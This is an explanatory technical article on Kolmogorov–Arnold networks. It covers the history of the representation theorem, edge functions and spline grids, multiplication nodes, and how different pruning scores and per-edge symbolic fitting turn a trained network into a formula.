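# Pruned Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and the extraction of symbolic formulas

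## What a Kolmogorov–Arnold network computes

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) is a kind of neural network, a function with many adjustable parts that a training procedure tunes until the function reproduces a set of examples. Most neural networks finish training as long lists of numbers, and even when they predict very well, people may be unable to tell from those numbers what relation the networks have learned. In a KAN, each adjustable part is a function of a single variable, which a person can plot as a curve. If training leaves only a few curves active, a user can delete the inactive ones, recognise each remaining curve as a sine, a square or a logarithm, and write the network as a short formula. The prospect of finding such formulas appeals to scientists because many laws of physics are stated as formulas.

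*KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed the Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) in its current form as an alternative to the standard design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). An MLP arranges its nodes in layers and connects every node to every node of the next layer. Each connection has one learned number, its weight. A node multiplies the incoming values by their weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A KAN has the same layout, but each connection applies a learned function to the value it receives, and the nodes only add the results.

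### The representation theorem and the dispute over it

The name comes from a theorem of the 1950s. David Hilbert had conjectured in 1900 that some continuous functions of three variables cannot be put together from continuous functions of two. Vladimir Arnold refuted him, and Andrey Kolmogorov then proved something stronger: functions of one variable are enough, if one may also add. For every continuous function $f$ of $n$ variables, each running from 0 to 1, there are continuous one-variable functions such that

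$$f=\Phi_1(s_1)+\Phi_2(s_2)+\dots+\Phi_{2n+1}(s_{2n+1}),\quad\text{where each}\quad s_q=\varphi_{q,1}(x_1)+\dots+\varphi_{q,n}(x_n).$$

Each inner function $\varphi_{q,p}$ acts on a single input, and each of the $2n+1$ outer functions $\Phi_q$ acts on a sum of inner-function outputs. With two inputs, there are ten inner functions and five outer ones. The equality is exact, and only addition combines the variables. Multiplication of positive numbers is a familiar example, since $xy=\exp(\log x+\log y)$.

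Kůrková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, gives an intuitive explanation for the $2n+1$ terms. Each inner function is a staircase, and the flat steps cut the $n$-dimensional cube into small boxes. With well-chosen steps, the inner sum takes a different value on each box, so the outer function only has to turn each value into the height of $f$ in that box. This fails on the slopes between the steps, so the construction uses several staircases with their slopes in different places. In the worst case, each of a point's $n$ coordinates lands on a slope of a different staircase, which spoils $n$ of the terms. With $2n+1$ terms, at least $n+1$ are still good, which is a majority.

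An exact match requires infinitely small boxes. Kolmogorov achieved it by repeatedly replacing every step with smaller steps. The limit of this process is a continuous, increasing function with a fractal graph.

Robert Hecht-Nielsen, a neural-network researcher, suggested in 1987 that Kolmogorov's theorem could help to explain multilayer networks. Girosi and Poggio (1989) disagreed in *Representation Properties of Networks: Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant*, and explained why in a longer memo that year, *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning* (Poggio and Girosi, 1989). A network has to give sensible outputs for inputs outside its training examples, and its output should not jump when a little noise shifts an input. Both requirements call for smooth functions, but Kolmogorov's inner functions are far from smooth. A cleverer construction cannot fix this in general, because Vitushkin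 had proved in 1954 that some continuously differentiable functions of two variables cannot be represented exactly using only addition and continuously differentiable functions of one variable.

They also objected to the outer functions. Learning normally means adjusting the parameters of a function whose form is fixed in advance, but the form of Kolmogorov's outer functions depends on $f$, and writing them down takes at least as many bits as writing down $f$ itself. If that is right, the theorem only moves the difficulty of representing $f$ into the outer functions.

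Kůrková replied by settling for approximation instead of exact representation. These fractal functions are limits of smooth ones, so a network that only needs to approximate $f$ can use smooth inner and outer functions, with finitely many steps and ordinary adjustable parameters. This answers both complaints for approximation, but the resulting networks are huge. Her upper estimate for the number of hidden nodes is $nm(m+1)$ in one layer and $m^2(m+1)^n$ in the next, where $m$ depends on the required accuracy and on how fast $f$ varies. With four inputs and $m=10$, the estimate is 440 nodes in the first layer and about 1.46 million in the second, far too many for anyone to read a formula from the network.

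The argument went on for decades, and Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *The Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem revisited*, still lists as a main obstacle that the outer function can vary wildly even when $f$ is smooth. He derives a modified theorem in which the outer function inherits some smoothness from $f$, but the inner function is discontinuous. This is progress for approximation theory, but formula extraction needs a handful of smooth functions with familiar names, which neither Kůrková nor Schmidt-Hieber set out to provide.

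Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping the theorem's fixed layout and allowing any number of layers, each with any number of nodes. They also assume that the functions people meet in science are mostly smooth and composed of few simple parts, so a smooth representation may well exist even though the theorem does not provide one. They compare this approach to that of physicists, who tend to care more about typical cases than worst cases. The assumption is reasonable but could be wrong. They know of no version of the theorem for deeper networks, so although the theorem motivates the design, it guarantees very little about a KAN with smooth curves.

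One function shows what the extra depth can buy:

$$f=\exp\left(\frac{\sin\pi a+\sin\pi b}{2}\right),\quad\text{with}\quad a=x_1^2+x_2^2\quad\text{and}\quad b=x_3^2+x_4^2.$$

Evaluating the formula takes squares, then sines, then an exponential, with additions in between, so a KAN with three layers of curves can follow it step by step. In the conference version of *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained such a network on 3,000 points and compared it with a two-layer network with nine hidden nodes, the theorem's $2n+1$ for four inputs. The three-layer network learned smooth curves and reached a lower error. The two-layer network learned wildly oscillating curves on some of its connections and began to overfit once its curves could hold fine detail. The comparison covers only one function, whose three-level formula matches the deeper network, and they say that the benefit of depth is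 hard to prove in general. Still, the two-layer network's behavior is roughly what Girosi and Poggio would have predicted for a network with the theorem's layout.

### Layers, edge functions and grids

The list of layer widths is the shape of the network. A [2,5,1] KAN has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, and the theorem corresponds to the shape $[n,2n+1,1]$. Write $x_{l,i}$ for the value at node $i$ of row $l$. The next row then follows from

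$$x_{l+1,j}=\sum_{i=1}^{n_l}\varphi_{l,j,i}(x_{l,i}),$$

where $n_l$ is the number of nodes in row $l$ and $\varphi_{l,j,i}$ is the edge function, the learned one-variable function on the connection from node $i$ to node $j$. A KAN layer is the whole set of edge functions between two neighbouring rows, so a [2,5,1] network has two layers, with ten edge functions in the first and five in the second. To make the network deeper one stacks more layers.

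The corresponding step in an MLP is $x_{l+1,j}=\sigma\left(\sum_i w_{j,i}x_{l,i}+b_j\right)$, where the weights $w$ and constants $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ is the same fixed function throughout. Shape means the same thing for both networks, but a KAN and an MLP of the same shape differ in what they can represent. An MLP connection can only multiply its input by a weight, so an MLP needs many nodes to approximate a sine. A single KAN connection can be a sine, or it can be a straight line, in which case it does the same job as an MLP weight.

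In practice each edge function has two terms:

$$\varphi(x)=w_b\,\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}+w_s\sum_i c_iB_i(x).$$

The fraction is a fixed curve called SiLU, which stays near zero for large negative inputs and close to $x$ for large positive ones. The sum is a B-spline, a smooth curve made of local polynomial pieces. Training adjusts the $c_i$ and the two scales $w_b$ and $w_s$. The $c_i$ start as tiny random numbers, so every edge function is initially close to a scaled SiLU.

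A B-spline is a weighted sum of smooth bumps $B_i$. The grid size $G$ is the number of intervals into which the input range is divided, and each bump is nonzero only within a few neighbouring intervals. With cubic pieces, which Liu and colleagues usually use, each bump spans four intervals and there are $G+3$ bumps in all. Changing one bump's coefficient therefore changes the curve only near that bump.

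The grid has to cover the values that reach it. With $G=5$, it starts with points at −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. Values inside the network drift during training, and if they come to lie between −3 and 3, the software stretches the grid to that range. A user can also make the grid finer partway through training. A least-squares fit carries the coarse curve over to the new grid, and training continues from there. An MLP has no grid to refine, so giving it more detail requires adding nodes and training the larger network from scratch. However, a Kolmogorov–Arnold network needs more parameters per connection, since each connection stores a set of coefficients where an MLP stores one weight.

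Fitting a spline directly to a function of many inputs takes too much data. Ten intervals in each of a hundred dimensions make $10^{100}$ cells, more than any data set could fill. A KAN avoids this by fitting only splines of one variable and combining them through its layers. Liu and colleagues give the example of $\exp\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\sin^2(\pi x_i/2)\right)$, a function of a hundred variables that a [100,1,1] KAN can represent with 101 curves. They also prove that if a function has a KAN representation with smooth enough edge functions, cubic splines can reduce the error roughly as $1/G^4$, a rate that does not depend on the number of inputs.

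### One input through a [2,1,1] network

Liu and colleagues use $f(x,y)=\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ as a running example. A [2,1,1] KAN represents this function with three edge functions: $\sin(\pi x)$ on the connection from $x$, $y^2$ on the connection from $y$, and $e^u$ on the connection from the hidden node to the output.

For the inputs $x=0.2$ and $y=0.6$, the first edge function gives $\sin(0.2\pi)=0.588$ and the second gives 0.36. The hidden node adds them to get 0.948. The last edge function turns this into $e^{0.948}=2.580$, which is the network's output because the output node has only one incoming connection.

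During training the network does not contain a sine or a square, only splines that have to imitate them. Suppose the edge from $y$ has the five-interval grid above, with its SiLU term at zero and its spline scale at 1. The input 0.6 is a grid point, and at a grid point just three cubic hills are above zero, with heights 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. To imitate the square, their coefficients have to be −0.0133, 0.3067 and 0.9467. The spline then gives

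$$\frac{-0.0133+4\times0.3067+0.9467}{6}=0.36,$$

which is right, and it would be right between the grid points as well, because a cubic spline can copy a square exactly.

A spline only approximates a sine. A five-interval spline that agrees with $\sin(\pi x)$ at the grid points gives 0.942 at $x=0.4$, halfway between two of them, where the true value is 0.951. The exponential magnifies this error, so with $y=0.6$ the network outputs 3.677 instead of 3.710, even if the other two edges are perfect. With ten intervals, the error in the sine drops below 0.001. Grids also need to move to cover the values they receive. The hidden node's value ranges from −1 to 2 when the inputs range from −1 to 1, so a grid that stopped at 1 would miss a third of the last edge function's input range.

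An MLP of shape [2,1,1] cannot represent this function. Its only hidden node receives one weighted sum, $w_1x+w_2y$, so its output is constant along every line on which that sum is constant. $f$ does not have this property for any choice of weights.

### Multiplication nodes

Products are the awkward case for a network that can only add. The route through logarithms works for positive numbers. For numbers of either sign a [2,2,1] KAN can use the identity

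$$xy=\frac{(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2}{4}.$$

One hidden node holds $x+y$, the other holds $x-y$, and the two output edges square them and scale the results by 1/4 and −1/4. For $x=3$ and $y=2$ this gives $25/4-1/4=6$, the product of $x$ and $y$. But a user sees four straight lines and two parabolas, and it takes some thought to recognize multiplication in them.

*KAN 2.0* (2024), a follow-up from Liu's group, reports this solution from a KAN trained on $xy$. The KAN in Liu and colleagues' conference version had learned a different one, $2xy=(x+y)^2-(x^2+y^2)$. So an addition-only network can represent even $xy$ in more than one way, and training can produce either of these solutions.

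*KAN 2.0* addresses this by adding nodes that multiply. Each layer first computes sums of edge functions, which the paper calls subnodes. Some subnodes pass their values on unchanged and become ordinary addition nodes. The others go in pairs to multiplication nodes, which output the product of each pair. A row with two addition nodes and two multiplication nodes therefore needs six subnodes. The software also allows products of more than two factors. The multiplication step has no trainable parameters, so the penalties that push an ordinary KAN towards few active edges apply unchanged. When trained on $xy$, the extended network used a single multiplication node and all its edge functions were straight lines, which made it very easy to read.

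The paper calls the extended network MultKAN but then uses "KAN" and "MultKAN" interchangeably, so a reader cannot tell from the name KAN alone whether a network can multiply.

Other papers have also adopted multiplication nodes. *SINDy-KANs* (2026), a paper on recovering the equations of dynamical systems, multiplies the incoming edge functions directly, without summing any of them first. An irrelevant input then needs an edge function that is a nonzero constant, such as 1, because a zero would make the whole product zero. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) states that multiplication nodes allow more compact networks for functions that contain products. *Inductive Biases in Field-Level Cosmological Inference from Galaxy Catalogs* (2026) includes them as an option because the observed properties of galaxies may be related through products.

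### Symbolic regression and the Feynman equations

Symbolic regression is the search for an explicit formula that fits data. Ordinary regression fits the constants in a formula whose form is already chosen, such as a straight line, while symbolic regression has to find the form as well. Many programs do this by building candidate expressions from a set of operations and functions and testing them against the data. Extracting a formula from a trained KAN is another method of symbolic regression.

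Liu and colleagues concede that ordinary symbolic regression would be a reasonable choice for a function like $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$, but they argue that the usual programs are brittle and hard to debug, because a failed run leaves the user with nothing to inspect. A KAN changes gradually during training, and the user can inspect its curves at every stage. They argue that a KAN is also useful when no formula in the available vocabulary fits. Their example is a Bessel function, a standard function of mathematical physics that symbolic regression can find only if its vocabulary already includes it. A spline can approximate the curve regardless. They are right about the spline, but an approximated curve is not yet a formula, and the claim about brittleness needs a direct comparison on many formulas.

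Such comparisons usually use the Feynman equations, a set of physics formulas named after Richard Feynman's lectures. A tester generates data from a formula and checks whether a method can recover the formula from the data alone. *KAN 2.0* gives the number of equations as 120 and describes a compiler that turns each into a KAN. The compiler parses the formula into a tree of operations, adds edges that pass their value on unchanged until every variable starts in the input row, and merges repeated variables. For the relativistic mass $m_0/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$, the resulting KAN has five edges.

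Each of these 120 formulas has a KAN whose edge functions are ordinary named functions, with multiplication nodes where needed, so the old worry about fractal functions does not arise for them. The compiler starts from the formula, however, while training starts from data and usually from a network with far too many edges. Whether training arrives at the same small network is a separate empirical question.

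## How nodes and edges are chosen for removal

A KAN's training can minimise the prediction error plus penalties that favour few active edges, with a chosen strength that sets how much the penalties count. They can flatten the unneeded edge functions, but these functions stay in the network until a pruning step deletes them. Whatever survives pruning ends up in the formula, so the formula's contents depend heavily on how the software measures the importance of a node or an edge.

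### The original rule

Liu and colleagues remove whole nodes, and they judge a node by its edge norms. The edge norm $|\varphi|_1$ is the average absolute output of an edge function over the data. An edge function that outputs 0.3, −0.5 and 0.1 on three data points has a norm of 0.3. Node $i$ of row $l$ gets an incoming score $I$ and an outgoing score $O$:

$$I_{l,i}=\max_k|\varphi_{l-1,i,k}|_1,\qquad O_{l,i}=\max_j|\varphi_{l,j,i}|_1.$$

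Each hidden node has two scores, the largest norm among the edges that enter it and the largest among those that leave it. The node stays only if both scores exceed a threshold, 0.01 by default.

Liu and colleagues print $\varphi_{l+1,j,i}$ in the formula for the outgoing score. This is almost certainly a misprint, because by their own numbering that edge starts one row after the node being scored. *KAN-AE with Non-Linearity Score and Symbolic Regression for Energy-Efficient Channel Coding* (2026) repeats it. In *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) print the incoming formula twice. *Constitutive Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (CKANs)* (2025), a paper on the mechanics of materials, gives the outgoing formula with consistent numbering.

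Here is the rule at work on a [2,3,1] network. The norms are invented.

| Hidden node | Edge from $x_1$ | Edge from $x_2$ | Edge to output | $I$ | $O$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.005 | 0.900 | 0.620 | 0.900 | kept |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.200 | 0.007 | 0.200 | removed |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.480 | 0.006 | 0.480 | 0.006 | removed |

Node 2 is removed because its incoming norms are all close to zero. Node 3 has a large incoming norm, but it is removed because its outgoing norm is close to zero. This leaves a [2,1,1] network with three edges. The edge from $x_2$ has a norm of only 0.005, but it stays because the rule uses only the largest incoming norm at each node.

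Edge pruning compares each edge's norm with a threshold separately. If it deletes every edge from the inputs other than $x_1$, the network then depends on $x_1$ alone. *API 7*, a guide to the official KAN software, describes a separate command for edge pruning and an option to pick the surviving nodes by hand. *PH-KAN* (2026), a paper on modelling physical systems through their energy, applies an edge threshold and a node threshold together.

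Deletion usually changes the predictions a little, so a refit follows. In the invented network, the value at node 2 hardly varies, so its outgoing edge function outputs nearly the same number, about 0.2 in magnitude, for every data point. Removing node 2 shifts all predictions by about that amount. Refitting easily corrects this by moving the remaining output curve up or down by about 0.2.

Refitting after pruning doesn't always restore accuracy. *Physical Analogue Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks based on Reconfigurable Nonlinear-Processing Units* (2026) describes KANs whose edge functions are electronic devices. A [2,3,3,1] network of this kind, trained on $\exp(\sin(\pi x_1)+x_2^2)$ without penalties, had a mean squared error of 0.008. After pruning to [2,1,1] and fine-tuning, the error was 0.0233, almost three times as high. *Geometry-Aware R-Structured Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) reports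 the opposite result for a [2,5,1] network. Pruning it to [2,1,1] and retraining improved the root mean squared error (RMSE) on test data to 0.00277 and reduced the number of parameters from 195 to 51. However, the number of parameters per edge rose from 13 (195 on 15 edges) to 17 (51 on three edges). The smaller network's curves were apparently more flexible, so pruning may not account for all of the improvement.

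### Constant edges and ignored nodes

The edge norm measures the size of an edge function's output, not how much the predictions depend on it. For example, an edge function that outputs 0.8 for every input has a norm eighty times the default threshold but carries no information about the data. A refitted network could do without it by raising a neighbouring curve by 0.8. Less extreme cases are probably more common. An output that varies between 2.9 and 3.1 has a norm of about 3, but only the variation of 0.2 carries information to later nodes.

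The norm also measures only an edge's own output, so it can be large even when the edge feeds a node that later layers ignore. The rule handles the simplest case by deleting any node whose outgoing edges are all below the threshold, and a second pass can then delete whatever fed only that node. But if a node's outgoing edges are weak but still slightly above 0.01, the rule keeps that node and everything upstream of it.

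A small norm can also be a poor guide to importance. In *CKANs*, the network learns the energy stored in a deformed material, and the stresses are derivatives of that energy. The paper reports that pruning often removed nodes that had little effect on the energy but a large effect on its derivatives. To illustrate, a function such as $0.005\sin(50x)$ has a norm of about 0.003, so the default threshold would remove it, but its slope reaches 0.25. The paper abandoned threshold pruning and relied on training penalties, replacing an edge function with zero only where the spline had become practically flat.

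The effect of a fixed threshold also depends on units. If a user records the target in kilometres instead of metres, the output edges of the same fit have norms a thousand times smaller, and some may drop below 0.01.

### Passing importance back from the output

*KAN 2.0* replaced the edge norm with an attribution score that works backwards from the output. Let $E_{l,j,i}$ be the standard deviation, over the data, of the output of the edge from node $i$ of row $l$ to node $j$ of the next row. Let $N_{l+1,j}$ be the standard deviation of the value at node $j$. Every output node gets a score of 1, and the other scores follow row by row:

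$$B_{l,j,i}=A_{l+1,j}\,\frac{E_{l,j,i}}{N_{l+1,j}},\qquad A_{l,i}=\sum_jB_{l,j,i}.$$

$B$ is the score of an edge and $A$ is the score of a node. The indices in *KAN 2.0* are inconsistent, so those used here follow its verbal description. An edge's score is the score of the node it feeds, multiplied by the edge's share of that node's variation. A node's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges.

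This score handles both failures. A constant edge has a standard deviation of zero, so its score is zero. An edge into a node that later layers mostly ignore also gets a low score. Suppose node P feeds node Q through an edge with standard deviation 2, and Q has no other active input, so Q's standard deviation is also 2. Q's only outgoing edge leads to the output and has a standard deviation of 0.02, and the output's standard deviation is 1. Then Q scores $1\times0.02/1=0.02$, and the edge from P to Q scores $0.02\times2/2=0.02$, even though its values vary widely. Units also cancel, since each step divides one standard deviation by another.

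The score takes little computation. One pass of the data through the network gives all the standard deviations, and one backward sweep then computes the scores with a division and a multiplication per edge, plus the sums.

*KAN 2.0* compares the attribution score with the local score on two equations. For $\exp(\sin(\pi x_1)+x_2^2)$, many edges in the first layer were active but led only to inactive edges, and the attribution score gave them low values. In $(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2+(x_3^2+x_4^2)^2$, all four inputs matter equally. The attribution scores reflected this, but the local score was higher for $x_3$ and $x_4$ than for $x_1$ and $x_2$. The paper calls this local score the L1 norm but defines it as a standard deviation, so it is unclear whether the improvement comes only from the backward pass or partly from ignoring constants. Two equations with known answers are also limited evidence.

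The software can also use these scores to remove inputs. *KAN 2.0* gives the example $y=\sum_{i=0}^{99}x_i^2/2^i$, with 100 inputs of decreasing importance. If only the first five score clearly higher than the rest, the software keeps those five. This loses little, because the first five terms account for 99.9% of the variance of $y$ when the inputs are independent and have the same distribution.

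The attribution score has its own weakness when edges nearly cancel. If two edges into a node have standard deviations of 1 and 0.9, but their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.1, they get ten and nine times the node's own score. These high scores are reasonable if a user deletes only one of the edges, because that would do real damage. Deleting both would change very little, but a user can't see this from any score that rates edges individually.

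It also helps to check which score is being used, because descriptions differ. *Many-body mobility edges in one dimension* (2026) lists scores for all 25 edges of a [4,5,1] KAN that classifies quantum states, and draws edges below 0.03 as dashed lines. A few scores are near 1 and most are tiny. The paper attributes the score to the KAN software but describes it as the average gradient of the loss with respect to the edge function's output. If that description is literally correct, the score differs from the one in *KAN 2.0* and would not screen out constant edges, because the loss can still be sensitive to a constant edge's output.

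### Shapley values

Fan and colleagues borrow a score from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint profit among players. Here the players are the $n$ nodes of one hidden row, and the score of node $i$ is

$$\text{Shap}(i)=\frac1n\sum_S\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr),$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of the other nodes and $v(S)$ is the network's mean output over the data when only the nodes in $S$ pass on their values. Put differently, the nodes join one by one, and the score is the average change in $v$ when node $i$ joins, over all possible orders.

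A row of $n$ nodes has $2^n$ subsets, which is 32 for five nodes but 65,536 for sixteen. Fan and colleagues therefore compute the score exactly only for rows of fewer than eight nodes. For wider rows they sample random orders of the nodes, optionally pairing each order with its reverse, and the sampling error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of orders. They prune one row at a time, starting from the input side, and score each row after pruning the rows before it. On networks with five hidden nodes, the exact calculation took 0.60 to 0.69 seconds, and sampling 1,024 orders took 0.81 to 0.86 seconds. These timings show that the method is fast on small networks, which don't need sampling.

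Their main claim is that the score is invariant to shifts, meaning that it stays the same when the scoring data come from a different range. They trained KANs with five hidden nodes on four functions, with inputs between −1 and 1, and scored the nodes on the full range and on each half of it, over 50 runs. The two highest-scoring nodes were the same on all three ranges for all four functions. With the norm-based score, the top node changed with the range for three of the four.

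The Shapley scores also changed with the input range. For $\exp(\sin(\pi x_1)+x_2^2)$, one node's share rose from 1% on the full range to 13% on the negative half. The difference from the norm-based scores is also smaller than it looks, because those scores add up to 1 on the full range but to as much as 1.75 on the halves. Fan and colleagues point to a node whose norm-based score rose from 13% on the full range to 27% and 32% on the halves, but as shares of the total, the last two figures are 17% and 20%.

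Using the mean output as the value has a deeper problem. All four networks have a single hidden row, so the output is the sum of the outgoing edge functions. Adding node $i$ therefore changes the mean output by the same amount whichever nodes are already there, and the node's Shapley value is the average output of its outgoing edge. The constant-edge failure then returns, because a node whose outgoing edge is constant at 0.8 scores 0.8, while one whose edge swings evenly between −1 and 1 scores zero, even if it carries all the information. Adding 0.8 to one outgoing edge function and subtracting it from another would also change both nodes' scores without changing any prediction. Fan and colleagues mention prediction error as an alternative value but prefer the mean output because it works without labels. For pruning, where the training labels are available, prediction error seems the better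 choice.

They then pruned the same number of nodes by each method and retrained. The table gives the test RMSE with its standard deviation.

| Function | Nodes kept | Norm-based | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 2 | 0.00055 ± 0.00008 | 0.00031 ± 0.00005 |
| $\exp(J_0(20x_1)+x_2^2)$ | 2 | 0.558 ± 0.030 | 0.536 ± 0.013 |
| $\tanh(5(x_1^4+x_2^4+x_3^4-1))$ | 2 | 0.129 ± 0.041 | 0.109 ± 0.013 |
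| $\exp(\sin(\pi x_1)+x_2^2)$ | 1 | 0.619 ± 0.015 | 0.612 ± 0.012 |

($J_0$ is a Bessel function.) Shapley pruning gives a lower error in every row, but the difference is large compared with the spread only in the first. Even in the first row, the norm-based scores from either half of the range would have kept the same two nodes as the Shapley scores. In the last row, both methods leave a [2,1,1] network. That shape can represent the function exactly, so errors around 0.6 mean that retraining failed from both starting points.

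To test formula extraction, Fan and colleagues scored one trained network per function on half the range and fixed the number of surviving nodes in advance. For one function, Shapley pruning led to $x_1x_2$ plus a constant, while norm-based pruning led to $-0.01x_2+0.01e^{x_1}$ plus a constant, which is useless. For the tanh function, only Shapley pruning recovered the right form, though with unequal coefficients. For the other two functions, both methods kept the same node and gave the same formula, which for the Bessel function contained $J_0(9.91x_1)$ instead of the correct $J_0(20x_1)$.

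The official software overwrites its stored edge outputs whenever the network processes new data, so a user who runs the network on an unusual subset just before pruning may delete the wrong nodes. Running the training data through the network first, as *PH-KAN* does, avoids this and takes very little extra computation. Fan and colleagues describe their baseline as magnitude-based, so their results don't show whether Shapley values improve on the attribution score, which ignores constants by construction.

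### Schedules and other ways to rank

Pruning can also happen during training. *KANELÉ* (2025), which puts KANs on reconfigurable chips, begins training without pruning. It then raises the threshold on edge norms, reaching 95% of the final value at a chosen epoch. This schedule keeps early pruning from interfering with learning. When a node has lost all its outgoing edges, the method also deletes its incoming ones, because the node no longer affects the output.

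The choice of score can matter a great deal in larger models. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of ranking hidden nodes for removal in an ordinary MLP. Ranking them by the size of their weights ruined the model once pruning went past 20%, but the model still worked after much heavier pruning when they were ranked by their activity on data. An audit of the paper's KAN found only 0.4% of edges inactive, so very few edges can be removed at that scale without affecting the model.

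*A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) trains a second neural network to predict which parts of a KAN can be removed, based on the choices of an "oracle" pruning procedure. The second network came close to the oracle on KANs trained to classify pictures of clothing, but a competing predictor did equally well on KANs trained to classify Japanese characters. Training such a predictor requires a large collection of trained KANs, which a scientist with one data set won't have.

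One can also prune parts of an edge. *Fisher Simplicity in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks and Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) proposes an exposure score for each of the bumps that make up an edge's spline. Exposure is high if many data points fall where the bump is nonzero and the network's output responds strongly to that edge. Removing a bump with zero exposure does not reduce what the data can determine about the edge's parameters. For any other bump, the paper argues that one has to evaluate the smaller model in its own right. The same caution seems sensible when removing whole edges.

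### Whether different seeds keep the same edges

A random seed fixes a network's starting values and often the order of its training data. If two seeds keep different edges, at least one of the resulting formulas needs to be checked again. It is hard to test whether two seeds keep the same edges, because two runs can learn the same function with their hidden nodes in a different order. Most of the published evidence on this is indirect.

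*Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) tried 468 seeds for a KAN and about 300 for an MLP (the paper gives both 280 and 334). Some KAN seeds ended with very large validation errors, while the MLP was fairly robust. Networks from such seeds are poor candidates for pruning, though the experiment measured errors and not which edges mattered. *Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) tested selection more directly, using KAN scores to choose input features on five overlapping portions of the data. It measured agreement between portions as the number of features selected in both divided by the number selected in either. Agreement was nearly perfect on a data set about diamonds. On handwritten digits, where many features are redundant, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 for four KAN-based scores, compared with about 0.86 for LASSO, a standard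 linear method. Redundant inputs probably make the selection of edges unstable too.

*KAN 2.0* gives an example using the relativistic mass $m_0/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$, with $\beta=v/c$ and $\gamma=1/\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$ as extra inputs, so that the answer is $m_0\gamma$. Training with one seed gave a network with two edges and a loss of $10^{-6}$. Another seed gave a network with a third edge, from $\beta$, and a loss of $10^{-4}$. To decide between the edges from $\beta$ and $\gamma$, *KAN 2.0* recommends trying each deletion. In a network that used both inputs, removing the edge from $\gamma$ and retraining gave a test RMSE of $6.5\times10^{-4}$, while removing the edge from $\beta$ gave $2.0\times10^{-6}$. The second network is more accurate, but the first is also valid because $\gamma$ depends only on $\beta$, so a single edge function of $\beta$ can replace it. The larger error may only mean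 that a spline fits a straight line more easily than $1/\sqrt{1-\beta^2}$.

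## How an edge function is replaced by a formula

After pruning and refitting, each surviving edge function is still a spline. Symbolification replaces the spline with a named function such as a sine or an exponential. The standard method, per-edge fitting, takes one edge at a time, compares its curve with every function in an operator library and keeps the closest match.

### Fitting one edge

An edge that has learned a sine rarely contains $\sin x$ itself. The curve may be stretched, shifted or upside down, so Liu and colleagues give each candidate function $f$ four adjustable constants:

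$$y\approx c\,f(ax+b)+d.$$

The software records the edge's inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ as data pass through the network. It tries many pairs of $a$ and $b$ on a grid, then searches more finely around the best pair. For each pair, the values of $f(ax+b)$ are known, so linear regression gives the best $c$ and $d$ directly.

The software rates each match by its $R^2$:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum(y-\hat y)^2}{\sum(y-\bar y)^2},$$

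where $\hat y$ is the fitted value and $\bar y$ is the mean of the edge's outputs. A perfect match scores 1, and a match no better than a constant scores 0. Suppose an edge turns the inputs −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 into 2.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.6 and 2.1. With $a=1$ and $b=0$, the square matches exactly when $c=2$ and $d=0.1$, so its $R^2$ is 1. For the absolute value, regression gives $c=2.14$ and $d=-0.19$, and $R^2$ is 0.918.

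Two $R^2$ scores close to 1 can look similar even when one fit is much closer than the other. The square root of $1-R^2$ is the remaining error as a share of the standard deviation of the edge's output. This share is 10% when $R^2$ is 0.99 and 1% when $R^2$ is 0.9999.

In the official software, one command lists the five best candidates for an edge, and another sets an edge to a function that the user names. The automatic mode puts the top candidate on every edge. *kan package*, the reference page for an early version, also describes a command that turns an edge back into a spline. In one of its examples, a sine matched an edge with an $R^2$ of only 0.81, and the software printed a warning to double-check the choice of function.

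Some users prefer a simple function to a slightly closer match, so a ranking can also penalise complexity. For example, suppose the software minimises $w\,m+(1-w)\log_2(1-R^2)$, where $m$ is a function's complexity and $w$ is the weight on simplicity. A straight line with $m=1$ and $R^2=0.957$ ranks above a sine with $m=2$ and $R^2=0.9999$ only if $w$ is above about 0.9.

*KAN PDE Solver*, a tutorial on differential equations, prints a complexity beside each $R^2$. There, the automatic mode replaced an edge function with a straight line at an $R^2$ of 0.957, which leaves an error of 21% of the edge's standard deviation. It probably selected the line for its simplicity, because the library also contained the sine, which could have matched about as well. A sine with a small $a$ is almost straight over a limited range.

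### From a [2,5,1] network to a printed formula

*Hello, KAN!*, the software's introductory tutorial, goes through the whole procedure for $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$. It starts with a [2,5,1] KAN with cubic splines on five intervals, and 1,000 noiseless training points. The training penalises large edge norms and adds an entropy penalty, which is small when a few edges carry most of a layer's total edge norm. After twenty steps, only one hidden node is useful. The RMSE is then 0.157 on the training data and 0.131 on the test data, which is poor because the penalties pull the curves away from their best fit.

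Pruning leaves a [2,1,1] network with three edges. Another 50 steps without penalties reduce the training error to 0.0047. The automatic mode then chooses a function for each edge from a library of ten: a sine for the edge from $x$ ($R^2=0.999987$), a square for the edge from $y$ (0.9999997) and an exponential for the output edge (0.999999).

These replacements still contain small errors from the splines, because the software fitted their constants to the spline curves. The tutorial therefore trains the network again without the splines. In the three functions, only the scales and shifts can change, four numbers per edge. After 50 steps the training error is $2.0\times10^{-10}$, about 20 million times smaller than before the replacement.

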